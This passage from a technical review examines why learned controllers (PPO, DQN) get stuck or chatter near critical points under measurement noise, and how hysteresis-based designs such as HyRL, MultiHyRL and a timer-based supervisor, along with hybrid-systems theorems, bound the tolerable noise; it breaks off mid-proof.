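The image shifts because the simulation centres it on the measured position. Every error changes sign at every sample, so a position error of (0.2, −0.2) becomes (−0.2, 0.2) after 0.05 seconds.

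Without noise, the vehicle got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starting points. It got stuck from many more in each of the three noisy settings, including the one with the small combined errors. The policy and the layouts were the same, so the noise must have caused the increase.

The cause of the few noise-free failures is less certain. De Priester and colleagues attribute them to the continuity of the policy, but the test layouts may also have contributed. The training obstacle was 2 units from the target, and eight obstacles with the spacing used in the tests cannot all be that close. Near the farther ones, the policy receives an image of an obstacle together with a larger distance to the target than it received near the obstacle in training.

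In further runs with obstacles of different sizes, the unmodified controller still got stuck from several starting points. When the obstacles moved at less than the vehicle's top speed, the controller crashed into some of them under position noise of 0.2 in each coordinate. In a simplified game of Capture the Flag with the same noise, it repeatedly got stuck in front of obstacles and lost to a controller with hysteresis.

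The position error always lies along the same diagonal, so the noise is more harmful for some directions of approach than for others. When a vehicle drives towards the target from the lower left, the whole error of 0.28 is perpendicular to its path and can change which side the vehicle appears to be on. The error doesn't change the apparent side of a vehicle coming from the upper left, because it lies along the path. The plots therefore include some approaches for which this noise signal is close to the worst possible and others for which it is fairly mild.

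### Fading actions and flipping choices

A system can get stuck at a critical point because a continuous policy's action fades to zero there, or because measurement errors make a discontinuous policy switch actions. The noise-free failures of 2024 fit the first explanation, because the network's mean output is continuous. The cause of the noisy failures is less clear, because whether a continuous policy chatters under alternating errors depends on how steep it is.

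Suppose a system is at distance x = 0.05 from its critical point, and the measurement error alternates between +0.2 and −0.2. The action is k times the measured distance, limited to the range from −1 to 1. With a shallow policy (k = 2), the actions are 0.5 and −0.3. Their average is 0.1, the same as the action without noise, so the system keeps drifting away at about its usual speed. With a steep policy (k = 20), the actions are 1 and −1, which cancel and trap the system near the critical point. Without noise, it would have left at full speed.

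The many additional failures in 2024 therefore suggest that the trained network is steep in front of obstacles, where it acts almost like a switch. This one-dimensional calculation is only a guide, because the vehicle has to turn before it can move sideways. But training would be expected to make the network steep. De Priester and colleagues point out that the best behaviour on such tasks is discontinuous while the network is generally continuous, which makes training difficult. A network has to become steeper near the critical point as it gets closer to the best behaviour.

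Even a continuous network can reverse its action abruptly if its input jumps. In the 2024 task, the heading error runs from −π to π, so when the vehicle faces directly away from the target, a tiny turn changes this input from one extreme to the other. De Priester and colleagues mention this second obstruction in a footnote but do not address it.

Either mechanism could explain the 2022 circle run. The run started at or very near the point where a continuous policy's action is zero, and the paper doesn't describe the noise's waveform or how steep the policy is. The DQN crash fits the flipping choice better, because a DQN policy has no intermediate actions to pass through, except possibly driving straight ahead.

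*A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (De Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) isolates the flipping choice in a later simulation, where a point z on a line has to settle at either −1 or 1. The hand-written policy u = −1 − z leads to −1, and u = 1 − z leads to 1. A neural network estimates the return of each policy, and the controller follows the one with the higher estimate, much as DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value. Without noise, every run in the test converged. With measurement errors alternating between +0.3 and −0.3 every 0.05 seconds, runs that started near zero chattered around it and reached neither target.

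In this example, the noise even pushes the system towards the critical point at zero. Suppose that z = 0.2 and that the noisy measurement determines both the choice of policy and its action. An error of +0.3 makes the measurement 0.5, so the controller steers towards 1 with u = 0.5, and z rises to 0.225. An error of −0.3 then makes the measurement −0.075, so the controller steers towards −1 with u = −0.925, and z falls to about 0.179. The system ends up closer to zero than it started because the wrong policy has a more distant target and therefore acts more strongly than the right one.

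De Priester and Sanfelice also tested a point moving in a plane with four targets and a reward with artificial ripples. Alternating errors of 0.1 in each coordinate caused chattering, and some runs reached no target. From at least one starting point, the system chattered even without noise. This can happen when the policies chosen on both sides of a boundary send the system back across it, so that its motion keeps switching the chosen policy. The policies in these tests were hand-written and only the estimates of their returns were learned, so the results support the explanation of the DQN crash but are not further cases of PPO or DQN failing. They are also not an independent replication, because both authors worked on the 2022 and 2024 papers.

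### How common the failures are

A single stuck run refutes the claim that a given policy always reaches its target under the noise in question. The 2022 and 2024 simulations therefore refute this claim for the policies they tested. They cannot provide a failure rate for PPO or DQN, partly because of the choice of starting states.

On the circle, one of the three starts in the first test was the critical point itself. If noise of 0.1 radians can hold the system only within 0.1 radians of that point, the dangerous starts make up about 3% of the circle. Three starts drawn at random would probably all have fallen outside that 3%.

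For the vehicle, the share of starts that fail depends heavily on the range of starts tested. If the vehicle always steers away from the centre line at full speed, Δt is 0.05, and the error alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, beginning with +0.1, the steps cancel for every start from y = −0.1 up to, but not including, y = 0.05. Above this strip, the first step takes the vehicle too far for the next error to reverse its choice of direction, and below it the first measurement already has the correct sign. In general, the strip is 2ε − vΔt wide, where v is the sideways speed. With the same policy and noise, a test with starts spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 would give a 15% failure rate, and one with starts between −1.5 and 1.5 would give 5%.

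The calculation also shows that, inside the strip, a noise signal fixed in advance works as well as an opponent who sees the vehicle's state, provided the signal alternates in step with the sampling. The 2024 tests use such a signal. The hybrid model in the same paper allows any error within the bounds, and the alternating signal is one extreme case. Neither paper describes a test with independent random errors.

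The 2024 tests used many more starting points, spread around the obstacles, but de Priester and colleagues give no failure counts. They plot the trajectories and describe the failures as few without noise and many with it. Noise makes failure much more common, but the plots don't show whether the failure rate rises from, for example, 2% to 20% or 5% to 60%.

Both papers also describe only one trained policy for each task, without giving the random seeds or repeating the training. PPO and DQN start from random network weights and explore at random, so a second training run could produce a steeper policy or one that reverses somewhere else. The region where noise of 0.1 does damage can therefore differ in size between networks.

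*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that repeated training is feasible on two chaotic systems. It compares ten PPO models at each of five settings of the entropy coefficient, the weight of a bonus for varied actions during training. Performance fell overall as observation noise increased, but raising the coefficient reduced the loss, up to an intermediate value. The 2024 obstacle policy used one setting, 0.001. If the coefficient matters as much near an obstacle, another value could change the number of stuck runs considerably. However, the study measures losses in performance, which can come from many small errors as well as from runs that get stuck at a critical point.

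Collision avoidance can also be measured by success rate. *SRL-MPC* (2026) tests a controller that repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, with reinforcement learning adjusting the planner's parameters. In random scenarios, it succeeded in 100% of runs when the measured positions of neighbours had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, and in 83% at 0.05 m. These percentages do not carry over to an unmodified PPO or DQN policy, because this controller relies on a planner. They are also averages over random scenarios, so a controller could score well while failing every time it meets an obstacle head-on.

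## Adding hysteresis, and comparing the overlap with the noise

A controller that stores which way it is going can keep going that way despite small measurement errors near a critical point. In 2022, de Priester and colleagues proposed Hysteresis-Based RL (HyRL), which trains one policy for each way round. A logic variable q keeps one of the two policies active until the measured state leaves that policy's region. The regions overlap around the critical point, and the width of the overlap determines how much noise the controller can tolerate. De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the noise magnitude ε. This is not always enough, because noise can shift the measurement by ε in either direction.

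### The seven steps on the circle

On the circle, a point has to stop at angle 0, and the critical point is at angle π. HyRL builds the controller as follows.

1. Train a PPO policy on the whole circle.
2. Search the trained policy for critical points. Here the search finds the one at π.
3. Split the circle there into M₀, the half from 0 to π, and M₁, the half from π to 2π.
4. Restrict the trained policy to each half. The result is a clockwise policy on M₀ and a counterclockwise policy on M₁.
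5. Extend each half past the critical point. For M₀, start near π and simulate the clockwise policy backwards in time for 0.5 seconds. In reverse, the point moves counterclockwise and crosses into the other half. Add the states it reaches there to M₀, and extend M₁ in the same way.
6. Train PPO again on each extended region, starting from the network of step 1.
7. Combine the two new policies. While q = 0, the clockwise policy is active, and q changes to 1 when the measured angle leaves the extended M₀. The switch from 1 to 0 works the same way.

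The extended regions run from 0 to 1.13π and from 0.87π to 2π. The overlap width w is therefore 0.26π, or about 0.82 radians.

The simulation time in step 5 controls this width. At the top speed of 1 radian per second, a half-second simulation can extend a region by at most 0.5 radians. The actual extension is 0.41 radians on each side.

Step 6 removes the second zero that a continuous policy must have on the full circle. The extended M₀ is only an arc, so a continuous policy can push the point clockwise from every angle on it except the target. De Priester and colleagues expect this retraining to be no more demanding than the original training, because neither network has to learn an abrupt reversal.

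In a test with noise of 0.1 radians on the measured angle, the point started at 0.75π, 0.9π, π, 1.1π and 1.25π, once with each value of q. HyRL brought it to the target in all ten runs, including the two from π, where the ordinary PPO policy got stuck under the same noise signal.

For the vehicle and its obstacle, they used DQN instead of PPO and added noise of 0.1 to the sideways position y. The vehicle started at y = 0, ±0.055 and ±0.15, again with each value of q. It passed the obstacle and reached the target every time with HyRL, but again crashed with the ordinary DQN policy.

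### Several obstacles and a second logic variable

When there are several obstacles, the controller also has to select which one it is avoiding. MultiHyRL, which de Priester and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores this choice in a second logic variable, λ. The variable q still sets the direction, clockwise for q = 0 and counterclockwise for q = 1.

Training uses a single obstacle, as it does for the ordinary controller. To find the critical points, an algorithm takes a grid of states and simulates two runs from points on opposite sides of each state. It keeps the states whose two runs move far apart, then repeats the search with starting points closer together.

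MultiHyRL builds the overlap without backward simulation, by combining the critical points and a margin around them, a strip along the centre line through the obstacle and the target, and a disc around the target. A classifier trained on labelled positions then smooths the boundaries. The designer therefore sets the overlap's width by choosing the margins. PPO trains one policy for each region, and leaving the region is penalised like a collision.

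To handle an obstacle elsewhere, the controller rotates and rescales the vehicle's position so that the obstacle and target match the training layout. It also surrounds each obstacle with a cell. Neighbouring cells overlap, because otherwise noise at the border between them could keep changing λ. If the vehicle leaves its current cell and several obstacles are possible, the controller picks one at random.

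MultiHyRL reached the target from every tested start in both main layouts and under all four noise settings, while the ordinary PPO controller got stuck from some starts in each. MultiHyRL also reached the target from every start when the obstacles had different sizes, and it hit none of the moving obstacles. In the Capture the Flag game, it led 6 to 1 in the last published frame.

The runs with heading noise alone do not test the width of the overlap. MultiHyRL's regions depend only on the vehicle's position, so heading noise cannot change q. It can only change the active policy's action, and that policy always goes round the obstacle in the same direction.

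The position-noise runs test the overlap with only one signal, which alternates along a fixed diagonal. The 2024 paper gives no numerical width for the overlap, so readers cannot tell from these runs how much more noise the controller would have tolerated.

### Inferring the width from starting positions

De Priester and colleagues infer the overlap width from their 2022 simulations. If the system goes one way from a starting point when q = 0 and the other way when q = 1, either policy can stay active at that point, so it must lie in the overlap.

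On the circle, this happened at 0.9π and 1.1π, so the overlap must be at least 0.2π, or 0.63 radians, which is consistent with the 0.26π from the region boundaries. In the obstacle problem, it happened at y = −0.055 and y = 0.055, so the overlap must be at least 0.11 wide. De Priester and colleagues compare both values with ε = 0.1 and conclude that both controllers are robust to noise of that magnitude.

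Noise in these runs complicates an otherwise straightforward inference. Suppose the vehicle starts at y = 0.055 with the policy that steers right, and the first error is −0.1. The measurement is then −0.045, so the policy stays active even if its region ends at 0.02. By the time a less favourable error occurs, the vehicle may be well inside the region.

If the first error was the same in the runs from −0.055 and 0.055, it shifted both measurements equally, and the bound of 0.11 still holds provided q did not change during those runs. If the first errors differed, the true width could be up to 0.2 smaller than the inferred one. The width on the circle would still be at least 0.43 radians, but there would be no useful lower bound for the obstacle.

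A more precise test would use exact measurements. The tester would place the vehicle at closely spaced positions across the centre line, set q to each value in turn, and record whether q changes at the first sample. A spacing of 0.01 gives the width to within 0.02.

### How wide the overlap has to be

The 2022 and 2024 papers both require only that the overlap be wider than ε. The following calculation, which is not from either paper, tests this criterion in one dimension.

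Let x be the signed distance from the critical point. One policy moves the system in the positive direction at speed v and stays active while the measured x is at least −w/2. The other moves it in the negative direction at speed v and stays active while the measured x is at most w/2. The noise is at most ε in absolute value.

Suppose first that the controller measures continuously and switches from the positive to the negative policy. The measurement must then be below −w/2, so the true x is below −w/2 + ε. After the switch, x decreases. To switch back, the controller would need a measurement above w/2, which is possible only if the true x is above w/2 − ε.

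If w is at least 2ε, then w/2 − ε is at least as large as −w/2 + ε. The system is already too far in the negative direction to switch back, and it keeps moving farther that way. The same argument applies to a switch in the other direction. Noise can therefore cause at most one switch, which may send the system the longer way round but cannot keep it near the critical point.

If w is less than 2ε, noise can trigger a switch in either direction whenever x is within ε − w/2 of the critical point, so the noise can hold the system there indefinitely.

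The factor of two appears because the worst error is −ε at one boundary and +ε at the other. In the 2024 model, each component of the error can take any value from −ε to ε, a range of 2ε. The published criterion would be correct if "magnitude" meant that whole range instead of ε.

Sampling changes the condition slightly. Suppose the controller measures every Δt and the newly selected policy takes effect immediately. After a switch from positive to negative, the system moves at least vΔt in the negative direction before the next measurement. Its position is then below −w/2 + ε − vΔt, and it must still be above w/2 − ε for noise to cause a switch back. This is possible only if

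ε > (w + vΔt)/2.

Endless switching therefore requires noise above this threshold. For w = 0, it reduces to the threshold of vΔt/2 for a policy without memory.

The table compares the conditions for the two tasks from the 2022 paper, in radians for the circle and in units of distance for the obstacle. The last column assumes v = 1 and Δt = 0.05, because the paper does not state the sampling time.

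| Task and overlap width | Noise limit under the published criterion | Limit with continuous measurement, w/2 | Limit with sampling, (w + vΔt)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle, w = 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Obstacle, w = 0.11 (inferred lower bound) | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.08 |

The circle controller passes easily at ε = 0.1 because its overlap is about four times the required 0.2 radians. Noise of 0.6 radians could make it chatter, even though the published criterion implies that it would withstand noise of that size.

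The benefit of sampling also depends on when the new policy takes effect. In the hybrid model of de Priester and colleagues, the action at each sample comes from the policy that was active before that sample, so a change of q affects the motion one sampling time later. In the one-dimensional calculation, the system first takes another step in its old direction, towards the boundary where it can switch back, so w must be at least 2ε + vΔt to exclude a second switch. With ε = 0.1, v = 1 and Δt = 0.05, the required width is 0.25, compared with 0.15 if the new policy acts immediately.

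### Whether the obstacle's overlap is wide enough

For the obstacle, the lower bound of 0.11 satisfies the published criterion because it exceeds 0.1. But if the true width were 0.11, noise of 0.1 could still keep the vehicle near the centre line.

The switching boundaries would be at −0.055 and 0.055. Suppose the vehicle is at y = 0.025 and steering left, in the positive direction. An error of −0.1 makes the measurement −0.075, which is below the lower boundary, so the controller switches to steering right. With v = 1 and Δt = 0.05, the vehicle moves to y = −0.025. An error of +0.1 then makes the measurement 0.075, above the upper boundary, so the controller switches back and the vehicle returns to y = 0.025. It can alternate between these two positions until it hits the obstacle.

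The successful runs from y = 0 do not rule this out. Noise can cause a switch only while the vehicle is within 0.045 of the centre line. A vehicle that starts at y = 0 and steers at full speed is 0.05 away after one step, so it escapes regardless of the noise, but a vehicle that starts at y = 0.025 may not escape.

Even an overlap of this width would help a lot. If the error alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at every sample, the strip of starting positions from which the vehicle never leaves the centre is 2ε − w − vΔt wide. With w = 0.11, the strip is 0.04 wide, compared with 0.15 for a controller without memory. Independent random errors would be even less harmful. If they are uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability of a wrong switch at y = 0.025 is 1/10, compared with a 3/8 probability of a wrong step for a controller without memory.

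The true overlap may also be wider than 0.11. De Priester and colleagues mention only the starts at ±0.055 as ones where the direction depends on q, which suggests that it did not at ±0.15. If so, and ignoring the effect of noise on this inference, the overlap at the starting line is between 0.11 and 0.30 wide. The required width of 0.2 is within this range, so the published runs do not show whether the overlap is wide enough. The 2022 paper's code constructs the regions, so checking their boundaries should answer this directly.

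### Comparing width and noise in several dimensions

In more than one dimension, w is the shortest distance across the overlap between the two switching boundaries. Two successive switches of q in opposite directions need measurements on opposite sides of the overlap, so these measurements are at least w apart. Each true state is within ε of its measurement. The system must therefore travel at least w − 2ε between the two switches, which takes at least

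(w − 2ε)/v,

where v is now its top speed. For the circle with noise of 0.1 radians, this is 0.62 seconds.

An overlap wider than 2ε excludes rapid switching for any pair of policies, whether a change of q takes effect immediately or later. Slow switching is still possible, because a poorly trained policy could carry the vehicle all the way back across the overlap, and the other policy could then do the same. The one-dimensional calculation avoids this only by assuming that each policy always moves the system in its own direction.

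The overlap width and the noise must be measured in the same norm. For the position-only noise of de Priester and colleagues, which is 0.2 in each coordinate but 0.28 in the Euclidean norm, the overlap should be at least 0.57 wide. An overlap of 0.25 would look sufficient if compared with the coordinate value of 0.2, but it is less than half the width that may be needed.

If the boundaries are straight and parallel, their direction matters too. Let n₁ and n₂ be the components of a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundaries, and ε₁ and ε₂ the largest errors in the two coordinates. Noise can then move the measurement towards either boundary by at most

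|n₁|ε₁ + |n₂|ε₂.

With errors of 0.2 in both coordinates, this is 0.2 when the boundaries are parallel to a coordinate axis and 0.28 when they run at 45 degrees. The required widths are twice as large, 0.4 and 0.57. A designer who doesn't know which direction the vehicle will approach from should use the larger width.

Position errors and heading errors have different units, so a single ε cannot cover both without a rule for converting one into the other. MultiHyRL avoids this problem for q by making its regions depend on position alone. If a region also depended on heading, a vehicle could be close to a switching boundary in angle but far from it in position.

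The comparison also has to use the narrowest part of the overlap that the system can reach. In the 2022 obstacle task, all the test runs started at forward position 0, but the critical points lie around 0.4. The overlap may be narrower there, and tests started at position 0 would not reveal it.

For MultiHyRL, the rescaling makes the overlap's width depend on the obstacle's distance from the target. The overlap is twice as wide around an obstacle 4 units from the target as around the training obstacle, which was 2 units away, and narrower around obstacles closer than that. The sensor error does not shrink with the overlap, so the controller can have a different noise limit at each obstacle. The overlap between neighbouring cells needs a separate check, because noise there can change λ even if q stays the same.

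The width of the overlap matters where the two policies lead the system away from the boundary in opposite directions. The two regions on the circle also meet at the target, where they do not overlap. Noise can keep changing q there, but this is not dangerous because the point stays close to the target, like the cart that had to stop at y = 0.

### Longer routes and late switching

In the noise-free tests, MultiHyRL typically took slightly longer paths than the ordinary controller. De Priester and colleagues consider this small loss worth the added robustness.

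On the circle, the longest detour equals the width of the overlap. A point that starts at 1.13π with q = 0 travels 3.55 radians clockwise, although the counterclockwise route is only 2.73 radians, so the detour adds 0.82 radians, or 30%. An overlap of 0.2 radians, the minimum for noise of 0.1 radians under continuous measurement, would limit the detour to 0.2 radians. A wider overlap protects against larger errors but lengthens the worst route.

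Part of this drawback comes from a poor initial choice of q. The 2024 tests set q and λ at random, which sends some vehicles the longer way even when measurements are exact. A controller could instead choose the shorter way from its first measurement and use hysteresis only afterwards. A noise-free run on the circle would then have no detour.

A vehicle that cannot slow down may not have room for a detour. Suppose its forward and sideways speeds are both 1, the obstacle extends a distance r to each side of the centre line, and the vehicle is a distance D in front of it. With noise of ε, the controller may keep steering right when the vehicle is as far as w/2 + ε to the left. The vehicle then has to move w/2 + ε + r sideways before it reaches the obstacle, so a guarantee for every start and every initial q requires

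D ≥ r + w/2 + ε.

Preventing repeated switching requires w ≥ 2ε. The vehicle can also turn in time only if ε is at most (D − r)/2. For an obstacle that extends 0.5 to each side and a vehicle 1 unit in front of it, the largest tolerable noise magnitude is 0.25. If the noise is larger, an overlap wide enough to prevent repeated switching makes the vehicle turn too late. This hand calculation assumes continuous measurement, and a delay between measuring and acting would lower the limit.

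Prieur and Trélat, in *Quasi-Optimal Robust Stabilization of Control Systems*, prove a related result about how much time hysteresis adds. Their controller takes the fastest route to the target except near the states where the fastest action is not smooth. Near those states, other policies first push the system away. For any bounded set of starting states and any extra time the designer will accept, such a controller can reach the target within the shortest possible time plus that extra time.

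The controller tolerates less noise when it is allowed less extra time, because a smaller allowance requires a thinner area around the critical states, where smaller errors can disrupt the controller. The theorem covers a class of systems whose speed is proportional to the action, and it excludes certain exceptional fastest routes. The permitted noise may also have to shrink to zero at the target so that the system can arrive there exactly. Prieur and Trélat do not expect the result to extend to all starting states at once, because measurement errors could accumulate along a long route and slow the system down.

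A controller can also switch too late when conditions change. In *RSCA*, Li studies a controller that switches from a fast learned policy to a slower planner when several prediction models disagree. At each step, the controller keeps 90% of the previous value of its switching signal, so a signal that starts at zero and should be 1 takes seven steps to pass one half. This agrees with the reported delay of 5 to 10 steps. Li reports 96% less chattering in noisy conditions but more failures when gravity rises sharply in a pole-balancing task.

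The size of that increase is uncertain. In one place, Li reports about 3 percentage points at extreme gravity, but elsewhere reports failure rates of 20% with memory and 0% without it at the highest gravity. Li's method also blends two controllers gradually and has no overlap region with two boundaries. It therefore illustrates how delayed switching can increase failures, but provides little evidence of how large the increase would be in HyRL.

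Regions also require the designer to know roughly where chattering will occur. De Priester and Sanfelice proposed a timer in 2025 for cases where this is hard to determine. After each switch, the chosen policy stays active for a minimum time. The controller shortens this time if a model predicts that another policy will soon offer a clearly higher return.

The prediction matters because a policy can become unsuitable before the timer runs out. In the task with four targets, de Priester and Sanfelice also tested a fixed minimum time. It worked from most starts, but some runs got trapped between regions. Runs with the predictive timer reached a target from every tested start, with and without noise.

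Like the overlap criterion, their guideline for the maximum time is too low by a factor of two. It sets the time above ε/v, where v is the system's highest speed, but Sontag's strategy of keeping a direction requires at least 2ε/v. A system that moves slowly near the critical point needs even longer. In their example with targets at −1 and 1, the noise magnitude was 0.3 and the maximum time was 0.5 seconds. Every tested run converged, but by a hand calculation, noise that follows the state could still keep the system moving between about −0.25 and 0.25.

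A controller can also store more information than one direction. Magro, Kussaba and colleagues (2017), in *Dual quaternion-based bimodal global control for robust rigid body pose kinematic stabilization*, use two binary logic variables to control the position and orientation of a rigid body. They describe the design as a compromise between memoryless switching and fixed-width hysteresis. Such designs are meant to save some of the time or energy that fixed-width hysteresis uses on longer routes.

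## What the theorems on hybrid systems guarantee

A general theorem in the framework of Goebel and colleagues covers controllers with memory, on systems far more complicated than a vehicle moving along a line at constant speed. If such a controller makes its target asymptotically stable without noise, and its hybrid model meets a few regularity conditions, the controller also tolerates some noise. The theorem does not specify how much. For a learned controller, the hardest condition to establish is usually that the target is asymptotically stable without noise.

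### The hybrid basic conditions

The hybrid basic conditions restrict the flow set C, the flow map F, the jump set D and the jump map G:

- C and D are closed, which means that they contain their boundaries.
- F and G are outer semicontinuous. If a series of states approaches x, and permitted values at those states approach y, then y is a permitted value at x.
- F and G are bounded on bounded sets of states, and F gives at least one value everywhere in C, as G does in D.
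- If F permits several velocities at one state, it also permits all their averages.

Baños, Davó and Cánovas point out in *On the robustness of hybrid control systems to measurement noise and actuator disturbances* that closed sets and continuous maps are enough.

The conditions ensure that the noise-free model includes every behavior that vanishingly small noise can cause. For example, if a vehicle is exactly on the boundary of D, a tiny error can put the measurement inside D and trigger a switch, so the noise-free model must also allow a switch there.

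The conditions reveal the fragility of an abrupt memoryless policy on the circle. With continuous measurement, the velocity changes from one extreme to the other at the point opposite the target. To be outer semicontinuous, F must include both velocities there, and it must then also include their averages, one of which is zero. The corrected model therefore has a run that stays at that point forever, so the target is not globally asymptotically stable and the theorem gives no guarantee for runs that start there.

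The same policy meets the theorem's conditions once the model includes sampling. A jump then sets the action every Δt, so the abrupt change in action is part of the jump map G, which doesn't have to include averages of the actions it allows. At the point opposite the target, G allows full speed in either direction, and both directions lead away from that point. Every run ends in a small arc around the target, so the theorem guarantees a positive noise margin. By the earlier hand calculation, noise of vΔt/2 is needed to keep the system at the point opposite the target. At a speed v of 1 radian per second, that is 0.025 radians for a sampling time of 0.05 seconds and 0.0005 radians for 0.001 seconds. The theorem applies in both cases, but the second margin would be too small to be useful with most sensors.

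### Some margin, but no number

Let K be a bounded, closed set of starting states from which noise-free runs converge, and let r > 0 be a distance. The theorem states that for any such K and r, there is a noise magnitude ε* > 0 such that every run from K with errors of at most ε* eventually stays within r of the target. The value of ε* may depend on both K and r. For example, getting the vehicle to end within 0.01 of the target may require a much smaller ε* than getting it to end within 0.1. In an unbounded space, there may be no single ε* that works for all starting states.

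The proof compares noisy runs with noise-free ones. Baños and colleagues state that for any tolerance, any length of time and any number of jumps, there is a noise bound below which each noisy run stays within the tolerance of some noise-free run for that long. Because of stability, the noise-free run is near the target by the end of that time, so the noisy run is too, and the comparison can start again from there.

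The proof that a noise bound ε* exists is by contradiction and does not give its value. If no bound worked, there would be a sequence of misbehaving runs whose noise shrank to zero. Under the basic conditions, some of these runs would approach a noise-free run that also misbehaved, which stability rules out.

The noisy run stays close to *some* noise-free run, but this may not be the one the designer had in mind. Baños and colleagues give an example in which a point moves to the right at speed 1 and jumps to the origin if it enters a wedge with its tip at (0, 1). A point moving along the line at height 1 touches the wedge only at the tip, where the model permits it either to jump or to continue. A computer program must implement one of these options. If the program makes the point continue whenever the model permits it, the slightest upward error causes a jump. If it makes the point jump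 whenever the model permits it, the slightest downward error causes the point to miss the wedge. In both cases the noisy run ends up far from the program's own noise-free run but close to the other run the model permits.

Even with hysteresis, a tiny measurement error at a switching boundary can decide which side of the obstacle a vehicle passes. The target stays stable if both routes lead to it, but the stability theorem doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will follow a particular route.

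### Margins with a formula

Some designs come with a formula for how much measurement noise is allowed. Prieur and Trélat, whose controller reaches its target in nearly the shortest possible time, give each policy seven nested regions. They require the noise to be less than half the smallest gap between successive regions. The same factor of one half appears in the condition that the overlap be at least 2ε wide.

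The noise must also be small enough for each policy to work as intended, for example to push the system away from the critical states. Both this second limit and the regions come from a continuity argument, so the formula gives a number only after someone has constructed the regions for a particular system and worked out how much noise each policy tolerates. Besides ruling out chattering, Prieur and Trélat prove that the system reaches the target. They also prove that their controller switches at no more than one moment after the start, because the fastest-route policy never leads back to the critical states.

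Attitude control offers a more concrete margin. *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Global Attitude Tracking* (Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, 2011) studies how to turn a rigid body, such as a satellite, to a desired orientation. A unit quaternion, made up of a number η and a vector p with η² + |p|² = 1, describes the body's orientation relative to the desired one. When the body is rotated by an angle θ from the desired orientation, η = cos(θ/2). Both η = 1 and η = −1 correspond to the desired orientation, and η = 0 corresponds to a half turn away from it, which is the critical case.

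The controller stores a value h, either 1 or −1, and turns the body towards η = h with angular velocity −hp. It keeps h until hη falls to −δ and then sets h to the sign of η. The overlap, where h can hold either value, therefore runs from η = −δ to η = δ. Mayhew and colleagues write that designers usually match δ to the expected noise, which agrees with the earlier calculation in one dimension.

For δ = 0.1, the controller reverses the direction of turning only when the body would have to turn 191.5° in its current direction to reach the desired orientation. Errors of up to about 11.5° in the rotation angle therefore cannot make it chatter. However, the body sometimes turns 191.5° when turning 168.5° the other way would have been enough.

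The stored value also makes a smooth Lyapunov function possible. Mayhew and colleagues use

V = 2(1 − hη).

While the body turns, V falls at the rate |p|². When h changes sign, V changes by 4hη, which is at most −4δ. V can decrease everywhere outside the target because it depends on h as well as position; no smooth function of position alone could do this on the circle. More generally, Cai, Teel and Goebel show in *Converse Lyapunov theorems and robust asymptotic stability for hybrid systems* that a smooth Lyapunov function exists for a hybrid system exactly when its stability estimate is robust.

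A real satellite has inertia, so Mayhew and colleagues also control it by torque and add its kinetic energy to V. With a torque gain c, each switch lowers this V by at least 4cδ. Without noise, the number of switches is therefore at most V₀/(4cδ), rounded up, where V₀ is the initial value of V. For example, if V₀ = 10c and δ = 0.1, the controller can switch at most 25 times. It may switch several times because a fast spin can carry the satellite past the half turn repeatedly before the controller slows it down.

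### Whether HyRL and MultiHyRL meet the conditions

In the 2022 and 2024 designs of de Priester and colleagues, q changes when the measured state leaves the active policy's region, so the jump set is the complement of the flow region. If the flow region is closed, its complement does not contain its own boundary, and the first condition fails. Adding the boundary to the jump set fixes this. Near the critical point, this addition is harmless as long as the overlap has positive width, because a system that switches at one boundary is still some distance from the other.

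The two regions meet at the target on the circle without overlapping, so the repair puts the target in both jump sets. The model then permits q to switch back and forth endlessly without any time passing. This switching does not move the point, and a controller that decides once per sampling time cannot switch this way.

A PPO policy that applies its mean action is continuous in its input, but a DQN policy jumps between a few fixed actions. In MultiHyRL, the input can also jump, as the heading error does when the vehicle faces directly away from the target. If every pixel of the overhead image is either black or white, pixels also jump between the two values as the vehicle moves. A sampled model can handle all of these jumps by allowing both actions at each one, but then every resulting run must reach the target. The same applies to MultiHyRL's random choice between obstacles.

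Careful modelling can therefore satisfy the basic conditions, but the general theorem also assumes stability, which modelling cannot establish. Neither paper states a stability theorem for its trained networks. Applying the general theorem would require showing that each trained policy either brings the system to the target from every point in its region or switches to the other policy only a limited number of times. The target may also need redefining, because a trained network seldom outputs exactly zero at the intended point. The closed loop may settle slightly to one side, in which case the theorem would apply to a small set around the target.

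### Switching to the policy with the highest value

The timer-based supervisor of de Priester and Sanfelice has a stability theorem. The supervisor chooses among several policies, each of which brings the system to its own target. For each policy q, a neural network V̂_q estimates the discounted return from following that policy. The simplest rule is to always follow the policy with the highest estimate.

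This rule produced the chattering described earlier on the line with targets at −1 and 1, under alternating errors of 0.3. De Priester and Sanfelice characterise such a critical state as one where two policies share the highest value, and following either one raises its own value and lowers the other's. A small error can then make the controller select the wrong policy, which brings the system back towards the critical state.

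Equal values alone do not trap the system. In the same example, the choice also changes near z = −1.6 and z = 1.6. To the left of −1.6, the rule selects the policy for the target at 1, because that policy moves the system to the right faster than the policy for the nearer target at −1. Noise can cause rapid switching near −1.6, but both policies move the system to the right, so it keeps going.

### A predicted minimum time

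The supervisor adds a timer to this rule. After each switch, it uses a noise-free model to predict the run under the new policy for up to a maximum time d_max. It then finds the first moment at which some other policy would be clearly better, meaning that

(V̂_other − V̂_q) / (|V̂_q| + a tiny constant) ≥ μ.

If the active policy has a predicted value of −0.40 and another policy has −0.35, the ratio is 0.125. The other policy then counts as clearly better for μ = 0.1 but not for μ = 0.15. The absolute value is necessary because returns are often negative.

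The minimum time for the new policy is the time until that moment, or d_max if no such moment occurs. The controller switches again only when the minimum time has passed and another policy has a higher value. The state of the hybrid model therefore consists of the system's state z, the timer, the active policy q and the current minimum time.

In the example with two targets, de Priester and Sanfelice set d_max to 0.5 seconds and μ to 0.1. This removed both the chattering around zero and the rapid switching around z = −1.5 and z = 1.5.

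### What the supervisor's theorem assumes and proves

The theorem assumes that the value estimates are continuous and that the policies and the system's dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steeply they can change. It also assumes that each policy makes its own target globally asymptotically stable and that each value estimate V̂_q strictly decreases with distance from the target of policy q. Under these assumptions, the supervisor preserves stability and prevents chattering for some positive noise magnitude.

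The proof uses the gap between the active policy's highest possible value and its current value,

L = V̂_q(target of q) − V̂_q(z),

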